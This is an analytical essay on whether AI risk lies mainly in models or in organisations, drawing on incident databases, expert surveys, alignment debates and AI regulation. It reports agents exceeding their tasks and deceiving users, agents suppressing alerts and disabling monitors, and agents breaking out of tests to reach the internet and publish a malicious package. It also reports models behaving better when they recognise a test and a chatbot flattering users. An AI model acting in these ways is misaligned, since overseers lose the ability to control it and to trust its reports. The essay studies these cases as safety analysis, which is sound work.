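Their clearest example of interaction comes from the courts, where people submitted false statements that a language model had generated. The researchers recorded both the model's error and the user's failure to check it, and judged that each was necessary for the harm. A database with only one label per incident would have recorded only one of these causes.

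The results also depend on the type of product and on who was harmed. Invented facts were a common failure in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common in systems that produce images, video or sound. Failures in development caused most of the harm to people using the AI, while failures in use caused most of the harm to everyone else. A database with more chatbot incidents and fewer video generator incidents would therefore make the risk look more technical, much as Lewontin's argument implies.

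An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those in 2025, in the category of malicious actors. It put 22% in the category of AI system failures. The tracker assigns only one category to each incident, so each of the court cases would have to be counted under the model's error or under something else, but not both.

Weighting incidents by severity would make the count better reflect the harm that a repair could prevent, but people disagree about severity too. In a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Repository, two expert reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

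METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the opposite impression from the deepfake counts. In 25 of its 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, the deception might have gone undetected even if the user had looked more closely. Every case has a technical cause because METR included only cases of that kind.

Even this list contains evidence for the organisational side. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if somebody had applied it. One could therefore call the list 100% technical, because a model misbehaved in every case, or 100% open to an organisational remedy.

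### How selection shapes the results

The mix of events in each of these collections depends on how events reach it. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on the press, which is more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than about a model that cheated on an internal test. Li and colleagues warn that sensational harms may be over-reported and problems in development under-reported. They also note that people may hide unauthorised use at work or university, so the bias doesn't always favour organisational causes.

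Differences in press coverage can distort the proportions in a database built from news reports. If 500 frauds and 500 internal model failures occurred in the same year, and journalists reported one fraud in five but only one model failure in 50, the database would contain 100 frauds and 10 model failures. Fraud would make up 91% of the records but only half of the events.

METR's 44 cases came from very different places:

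- 18 were from METR's own tests of models.
- 24 were from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
- Two came anonymously from companies.

Anthropic's large share probably reflects what it publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also chose the 18 as the most interesting of the cases it had quickly reviewed. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

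The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation, found nearly 700 incidents in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or was covert or deceptive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The centre drew them from conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. People post conversations that surprise or annoy them. A rise in such posts could mean that models misbehave more, that more people use them, or that complaining about them has become popular.

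Companies seldom disclose the causes that press reports leave out. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had started to record public responses from the companies concerned, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. More is known about the death of Elaine Herzberg because public investigators published enough for a later study to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Other incidents may have just as many causes that nobody has investigated.

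The meaning of "incident" also varies. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the OECD's definition requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. If an agent cheated in one of METR's tests and harmed nobody, that would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

The technical share of the risk also depends on whether a fault that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many. Suppose one faulty model gives bad advice in 1,000 clinics, and five other clinics make unrelated management mistakes. The technical share is one in six if the model counts once, but more than 99% if every clinic counts. Neither method is obviously wrong. A researcher looking for distinct faults to repair would count the model once, while someone measuring how many clinics were harmed would count all 1,000.

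None of these collections measures severe harm that has not happened yet. Consider a danger with a 1% chance each year of killing a million people. On average it costs 10,000 lives a year, but the chance that five years of records contain no such disaster is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

A database would very probably show no deaths from what might be the largest risk. METR's cases may provide some warning of it, because they show, before anyone is badly hurt, what models will do. But nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster from 44 selected cases without a theory of how such cases lead to disaster.

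### Whom experts hold responsible

Data on rare disasters is scarce, so researchers can ask experts for their judgement. A three-round survey in late 2025 recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries. Between rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings.

They rated the severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 to 5. Three risks shared the highest average, 3.49: models with dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The first begins with what models can do, the second begins with the pressures on organisations, and the third involves people who mean harm, so the ranking doesn't favour the technical or the organisational view.

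The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If current practices continued, they put it at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. With sensible, affordable precautions, the estimates fell to about 12% and 7%.

These probabilities deserve caution. Some participants nominated themselves, and participants rated only the risks they knew about. Specialists also often give extreme events higher probabilities than generalists with good forecasting records do. Finally, the experts had to imagine the precautions themselves.

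The pattern was clearer for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Members of the public affected by AI generally received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Deployers were in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. These ratings fit poorly with governance that concentrates on the organisations using AI.

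This doesn't mean the experts think the risks are mainly technical. A developer trains the model, but it also sets the safety budget and decides when to release. The survey's definition of responsibility combined an actor's duty to respond, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A developer could therefore get a 5 because it caused a problem or because nobody else has the skills to fix it.

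The ratings did have one advantage over percentages, since they didn't have to add up to a fixed total. An expert who thought a developer and a regulator could each have prevented a disaster was free to give both a 5.

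## Would solving one side of the problem be enough?

Working brakes are necessary for a safe car but not sufficient, because the driver may be drunk. We can also ask whether technical alignment, meaning methods that make a model reliably do what its developer or user intends, is necessary or sufficient for AI safety. It would be sufficient if nothing else had to go right, and necessary if no law, safeguard or good management could make up for its absence.

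### Is alignment sufficient?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *Science* that technical research alone couldn't answer critical questions about AI safety. In their abstract, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they complained that big AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that handled harms from existing products. They concluded that only a socio-technical approach could truly limit the dangers. But at a Stanford workshop that November, Lazar said the best hope was to combine technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power (Stanford HAI, 2024).

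In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that alignment would be enough only if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and no catastrophe could come from the combined effects of many systems.

Image generators show how much depends on those people. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, checks on users' requests and bans for abusers. Casper, who studies deepfakes, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that there was no sign of an online community regularly using DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of people without their consent. But four months after DALL-E 2 came out, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable model whose training data included a lot of pornography, and such images are now easy to make. Stable Diffusion was arguably well aligned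 with the people making these images, since it produced what they asked for.

Even well-meaning companies may spend too little on safety. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls protection from extinction a common good, because everyone benefits from it whoever pays. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The owner may still find the system worth running, because their chance of dying is only one in a million. If companies ran 10,000 such systems, the chance of extinction would be about 1%.

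Basu's *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. The profits below are invented and given in billions of dollars, after subtracting each company's share of the damage from rushing.

| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Company A rushes | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

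Each company earns 2 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn 6, although they could have earned 10 each. An alignment method wouldn't change this if it took time or money to use.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2026 that competition and liability already give companies sufficient reason to build safe systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. This is plausible for harms that customers notice and courts can put a price on, but much less so for a disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only 1% of that amount.

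The heads of several rival companies seem to agree that they need to coordinate. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. Companies stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would want this, but their statements also fit the explanation that the investor Steve Eisman gave CNBC, which is that they were trying to manufacture a crisis to get regulation that would protect them from competitors.

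Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger" on the way to good alignment. Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, so it does little harm. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy, so companies have a huge incentive to deploy it.

| Share of tasks that go badly wrong | Tasks people give it each day | Serious failures each day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
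| 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 0.00001% | 100 million | 10 |

From the first row to the second, the system becomes 50 times more reliable but causes 2,000 times as many failures. People who understand the danger can still fail to prevent it. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta was to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk despite her commands to stop.

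A reader of Casper's post made the best case that alignment would nearly be enough. The reader argued that if people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, they could use those systems to solve most coordination problems, and today's institutional difficulties would soon be obsolete. But Krueger argues that if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, many people would start exploiting flaws in the rules that nobody had been clever enough to exploit before, and that if Sam Altman alone did, the result would be an extreme concentration of power. Greater intelligence makes both cooperation and cheating easier, and aligning an AI with a user or developer doesn't determine whether that person will cooperate or cheat.

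### Can anyone guarantee alignment?

Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, attacks the idea from three directions.

1. **Alignment is not well defined.** People disagree about what they want, and they change their minds.
2. **Alignment is not solvable.** Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it in every situation it encounters.
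3. **Alignment is not sufficient.** Systems that each meet their target may still do serious harm together, or through their effects on society.

To show that the target of alignment can be hard to define, Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would reasonably have considered this helpful. If transformers later did terrible damage, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences. Großmann concludes that alignment has to mean meeting a target that somebody fixed in advance. AI systems may also change the target, for example by making people more willing to let AI act for them.

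A developer can work on preventing blackmail or break-ins without settling what humanity values, so vagueness is a smaller problem than it may seem. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified targets under restricted conditions.

The argument about guarantees uses results from computer science. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can solve every case of it. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that it is undecidable whether a system able to run any program satisfies an alignment property on all possible inputs. The usual reasoning behind results like this is short:

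1. Assume that a checker could examine any program and always report correctly whether it would ever delete a certain database.
2. Take any program P that can't delete the database, and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes the database.
3. The new program deletes the database exactly when P eventually finishes.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

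Simpler networks, which pass information from input to output once, always finish running. Checking them is possible in principle but NP-hard, meaning that every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible input combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test one at a time.

These proofs rule out a universal checker but leave open a proof about one particular system, especially one built to be easy to check. Turing's result also applies to ordinary software, yet aircraft fly safely under software control because engineers write restricted programs and test them heavily. The paper's title therefore claims more than its mathematics proves. As Großmann acknowledges, the results are about the worst case and limit the prospects for a general certificate.

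AI developers can't easily restrict a trained model in this way. One proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a precise safety specification with a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks an AI system against both. Großmann replies that the guarantee would be only as good as the specification and the model of the world, and that their accuracy is a strong assumption when the environment keeps changing.

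### When every system does its job

Some of the evidence that aligned systems can form harmful groups comes from experiments. In one by Shen and colleagues, which Großmann cites, models trained to follow Claude's constitution worked either alone or in organisations of several agents. The organisations met their business goals more effectively but scored worse on ethics. In another experiment, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially changed what they decided, even though the models and instructions stayed the same.

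Großmann admits that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially. The studies do show that safety training doesn't reliably carry over from one agent to a group, which is worrying for a developer that tests its models one at a time. The evidence from the Hugging Face attack has the same limitation. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but carried on because "peers doing it", which suggests that groups can make behaviour worse. But OpenAI had already found reward hacking in the training of these agents, so the attack isn't an example of aligned agents going wrong as a group.

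Predictive policing is a clearer example because each part works as intended. In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Software sends each day's patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records two crimes wherever it goes. After 30 days the records show 71 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. Every record is accurate, but the totals now appear to justify never patrolling the second district. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues that found this kind of runaway feedback.

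An alignment researcher could reply that the software had the wrong target, because the police really wanted to find crime wherever it happened. This is a reasonable way to use the word "alignment", but it makes alignment much harder to establish. If an aligned system must never contribute to a bad outcome for society, alignment is sufficient by definition, but a developer can no longer establish it by examining the model.

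### Is alignment necessary?

Casper's post goes beyond the claim that alignment isn't enough. Judging by the history of war and engineering disasters, Casper thinks it very unlikely that the people who trigger an AI catastrophe will have been following the best safety practices of their time. The main example is nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities, so the technical problem is almost solved, yet the world remains in danger because of its institutions. In the comments, Casper added that AI alignment is more likely than not already good enough.

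Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment would be enough. Many of its best-known researchers regularly discuss governance and competition between companies, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, had moved from technical work to governance. Casper answered that many researchers nevertheless act as if alignment were enough. Byrnes objected that it is circular to infer this from technical researchers doing technical research. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, the official research agenda, supports Byrnes to some extent, since it gives societal resilience its own chapter, alongside those on building and controlling AI systems.

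Byrnes agreed that a catastrophe would probably not come from people following best practice, but didn't think this made alignment research less necessary. Byrnes argued that to avoid extinction, people must either never build AI far more capable than themselves, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone follows them.

Byrnes drew a comparison with biology laboratories. The most secure kind, BSL-4, is for work with the most dangerous germs. Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker BSL-2 precautions. Inventing BSL-4 was clearly still worthwhile. Some people should make BSL-4 laboratories cheaper and easier to use, while others press scientists to use them or argue against the riskiest research altogether.

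Casper's prediction can't settle the question, as the two invented industries below show. Each has 100 developers, and a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident.

| | Best practice works and most follow it | Best practice is useless and few follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 90 | 10 |
| Risk from each careful developer | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected accidents | 1.09 | 10 |
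| Share caused by careful developers | 8% | 10% |
| Expected accidents if all were careful | 0.1 | 10 |

Careful developers cause few accidents in either industry, as Casper expects. But enforcing best practice would prevent most accidents in one industry and none in the other, where researchers would first have to invent something better. To choose between the two, we need to know whether best practice works.

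Casper has some evidence that technical knowledge alone is not enough. In the interview with Shapira, Casper listed three public failures from 2025 and early 2026: a version of ChatGPT flattered users dangerously, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later undressed people in photographs. Researchers had understood the problems behind all three by the end of 2023, and simple measures fixed them. For every catastrophe that careful people cause by honest mistake, Casper expects 10 or 100 from people who are careless or malicious.

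These examples are all chatbots and image tools, and success with them may not carry over to agents that look for ways around a limit. People closer to that problem are less confident. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic ammette*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

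The 2026 break-ins support parts of both positions. As Casper would expect, the companies had neglected precautions they already knew about. Anthropic hadn't checked that its tests were sealed, and OpenAI hadn't run its own monitors on the agents. The damage was also limited, and the companies had time to respond. But these were leading developers with large safety teams, and Anthropic's audits had missed one model's habit of explaining away evidence of real harm. Byrnes could fairly say that Anthropic couldn't have followed a best practice for detecting that habit before somebody had devised one. The incidents weren't catastrophes, so they are weak evidence about which kind of failure would cause one.

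### Could alignment research make things worse?

In 2025 Casper told Byrnes that alignment solutions should exist but got too much attention. By 2026 Casper had gone further, and would probably press a button that stopped research on making superhuman systems follow their creators' goals, but not one that stopped research on making models safer by removing dangerous abilities.

One reason is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase the total amount of coal people burned, because they made steam power cheaper to use. The risk from AI can be written as

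R = N × r

where N is the number of times people use a system and r is the risk each time. If alignment research halves r and companies respond by using the system three times as much, R rises by 50%. Krueger's ditch of danger is another case of the same thing.

However, total risk rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the risk per use falls. If a new method made each use 1,000 times safer, people would have to use the system more than 1,000 times as often before total risk rose. The paradox is therefore a good argument against small improvements that make companies overconfident, but a weaker one against research that might solve most of the problem. Casper's proposal would also be dangerous if alignment research stopped while companies kept making models more capable. Casper also wants AI development to slow down, by a factor of ten if possible, but a government might adopt only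 half of the plan.

### How much can society make up for?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, proposed an early model in which technical and social solutions partly substitute for each other. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes this model using two quantities.

- **Efficiency** compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. A system that costs twice as much is 50% efficient.
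- **Safety** is the share of a system's output that its user expects to keep, with the rest going towards ends the user didn't choose.

If researchers could build systems that were safe and fully efficient, nobody would have a reason to choose an unsafe one. If safe systems are less efficient, society has to persuade or force people to use them.

In an invented example, an unsafe system produces 100 units of value and its user keeps 95. A safe system that is 90% efficient produces 90, and the user keeps them all. The user will choose the unsafe system for the extra 5 units, but a 10% tax on what the user keeps from it would reduce 95 to 85.5 and make the safe system more attractive. If the safe system is only 10% efficient, the user gets 10 units from it, and the tax would have to exceed 89% to make the user switch. Few governments could enforce such a tax, and users would have a strong incentive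 to hide their systems or move them abroad.

Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap. Researchers might prefer to work on safe projects, and light regulation could make unsafe ones slightly harder. A tenfold gap would probably be too much, because resources invested in unsafe systems would grow so much faster. If g is the ordinary growth rate and unsafe investments grow k times as fast, the ratio of unsafe to safe resources increases over T years by a factor of

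e^((k − 1)gT)

Christiano estimated that a tenfold advantage would multiply the influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Growth rates of 3.8% and 7.7% a year reproduce those figures. The table shows what would happen if unsafe systems started with 1% of resources.

| Advantage of unsafe systems | Unsafe share after 10 years at 3.8% growth | At 7.7% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.04% | 1.08% |
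| 10 times | 24% | 91% |

Christiano concluded that researchers should aim for safe systems that are about 90% efficient. Raising efficiency from 10% to 90% would help more than raising it from 1% to 10%, since society would probably fail to cover the gap left at either 1% or 10%. Systems don't need to be perfectly efficient, because social measures can cover the last 10%. Anthropic made a small trade-off of this kind when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5 despite its slightly worse alignment scores.

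The model doesn't cover misuse or harm from groups of aligned systems. It treats a fraudster's obedient deepfake generator as perfectly safe because the user keeps control of the output. It also assumes that users know how safe a system is, but a real AI system might behave well until it had a chance to take everything. An average can represent such a system, but a 5% chance of losing everything is very different from a steady loss of 5%.

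The speed of AI progress also matters. If AI went from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in days or weeks, the first project to get there might take over the world before any rival caught up. A careful project with a big enough lead could then succeed with a system ten times less efficient, since it would need ten weeks instead of one. Christiano considered this scenario unlikely. But according to Zvi in *AI #195*, Christiano appeared on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how fast AI was advancing.

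### Can institutions cope without a technical solution?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest argument that organisational measures can be enough. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. On their view, AI affects the world through people and organisations. A new ability does little until companies have built it into products and workers have changed their routines, which can take years. At each step somebody can test the system, limit it or refuse to use it, and regulators can learn from early failures. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

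Their most recent essay, from September 2026, gives technical work a clear role. TecnoAndroid reports that they criticise both the pessimism of some safety researchers and the complacency of some cybersecurity experts. They treat alignment as one of four layers of protection. The others are control, which includes isolation and live monitoring; defence, in which organisations use AI to protect themselves against AI-enabled attacks; and resilience, which means having plans to restore systems after a successful attack.

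If each of four layers of protection misses one dangerous event in ten, and the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 will get past all four. But if one event in 100 can defeat every layer at once, the combined failure rate is about one in 100. A very capable system might do this by deceiving its monitors, escaping its isolation and disabling the defences of the organisations it attacks. How much the layers help therefore depends largely on how capable the systems become.

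The break-ins are a problem for the part of the argument that relies on slow adoption, because they happened while companies were still testing their models. The years hospitals or banks take to adopt a model offer no protection at that stage, but isolation and monitoring do. This may be why the layered approach is more convincing than the comparison with electricity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the opposite case, most fully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More resources can help an AI agent achieve almost any goal. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), published after the break-ins, Soares points out that the agents had sought internet access and predicts that later ones could seek energy, computing power or people willing to help them escape. "We're not there yet," Soares said, "but that's the trajectory we're on." If such a system became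 more capable than its overseers and had the wrong goals, they could no longer switch it off or take back what it had gained.

Institutions usually learn by making mistakes, but this argument implies that they would not survive the important one. Shapira, who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky, identified this as the main disagreement with Casper, who expects the world to be more forgiving. Suppose institutions need five serious failures before they learn to manage AI. They have a 99.5% chance of getting through all five if each has a 0.1% chance of being irreversible, but only a 3% chance if each has a 50% chance of being irreversible. Nobody has a good way to measure that probability for systems that don't exist yet. The July agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything, and people recovered from what they did. But the argument assumes only that an agent takes resources for an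 ordinary purpose, which these agents did.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objects that people in the AI industry are setting the terms of the public debate about extinction. That is a good reason to distrust their estimates of the probability of extinction, but it doesn't answer the argument about resources, which has to be judged on its merits.

Soares thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve with enough time. Großmann quotes MIRI's 2026 position that, until it is solved, "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether". Soares wants a global agreement to slow development down. The pair are the most certain that institutions can't manage advanced AI without a technical solution, yet they rely on institutions to provide the time to find one. If unsafe systems are many times more productive than safe ones, the pair's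 plan will need the kind of international cooperation that Christiano said would be surprising.

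## What does each view ask of law and of organisations?

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States contain duties concerning both models and company procedures. A regulator would only need to test each model and approve or reject it if all the danger lay in models, or to inspect company procedures if it all lay in organisations.

| Rule | Duties about the model or system | Duties about the organisation |
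|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems | Suitable accuracy and security; representative training data; automatic logs; controls that let a person step in | Risk management; quality management; documentation |
| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Suitable input data, where the deployer controls them | Trained overseers with real authority; monitoring; telling workers about the system |
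| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Model evaluations; safeguards | Clear responsibility for risk; incident reports with root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | A report on each new model; assessment of catastrophic risks | A published safety framework; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must build such a system so that a person can understand its output and stop it. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Each duty does little without the other, because the person overseeing the system must be both able and allowed to stop it.

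These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed part as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. An EU employer that lets software reject applications nobody has read therefore has no duty under these rules to put a trained person in charge until December 2027, though data protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone.

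The amendments also make technical testing for bias easier. A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of that information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers and deployers now have a broader legal basis for using it to detect bias.

### Root causes in Brussels and Sacramento

The EU code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which discussed the code's third draft, pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code is more specific and requires signatories to describe the model outputs that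 led to the incident and the factors behind them, including any safeguards that failed.

A company could do this and still end its investigation too early. Aviation investigators use a scheme with four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the organisation. If Anthropic had looked only at the unsafe act, it would have recorded that Mythos 5 published a malicious package but missed the open internet connection and the decision to leave some exercises out of the model's training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, so that investigators can test competing explanations.

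California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). Its most extensive duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as "documented technical and organizational protocols". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar words and is meant to satisfy both the California law and the EU code.

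Under SB 53, the company writes its own safety standard, and the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. The state can fine the company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow that standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists reporting critical safety incidents among the duties, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the definition.

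### Do the organisational duties work?

Researchers have studied human oversight more than any other organisational duty, and many of the results are discouraging. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
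|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Experience reduced it in this study, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The sample was small, and other research suggests a weaker effect. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled several earlier studies and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

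People can also make a good system worse by overruling it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. A recruiter who has information about the job that the software lacks may therefore be a useful check, but one who only glances at the scores probably isn't.

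Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight, and concluded from the research that people can't do what most of these policies require. Worse, the presence of an overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. To show this, a company could test its organisation the way engineers test a model, by slipping known errors into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

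New York City tried a different duty. Since July 2023, employers that use software to "substantially assist" hiring decisions have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audit also wouldn't detect the bias towards machine-written résumés that Xu and colleagues found, because it compares only groups defined by sex and ethnicity.

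In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices to applicants from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software, and an employer largely decides for itself whether its software assists a decision "substantially". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing was required to publish.

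City officials also did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The New York results are strong evidence against a disclosure rule that lets companies decide whether it applies to them, but weaker evidence against organisational duties in general, because the city barely enforced this rule.

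### What model tests miss

Model evaluations have also failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The results of its usual tests and of a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company later suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. Testing one change at a time would not have revealed the problem.

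A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations but recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those. The rate that the developer observes is

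observed rate = p × (1 − r)

If p is 5% and r is 90%, the developer sees misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

Monitoring a model in use avoids part of this difficulty, but only while the monitor works. METR listed 44 incidents, and in none of them had an agent effectively disabled a monitor. But in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

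### Assessors inside the companies

One response is to assess the developer as well as the model. Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's account of its external testing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

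Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says the six received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessment teams use. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

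Only METR has this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. CNA reports that experts have questioned assessors' independence for this reason.

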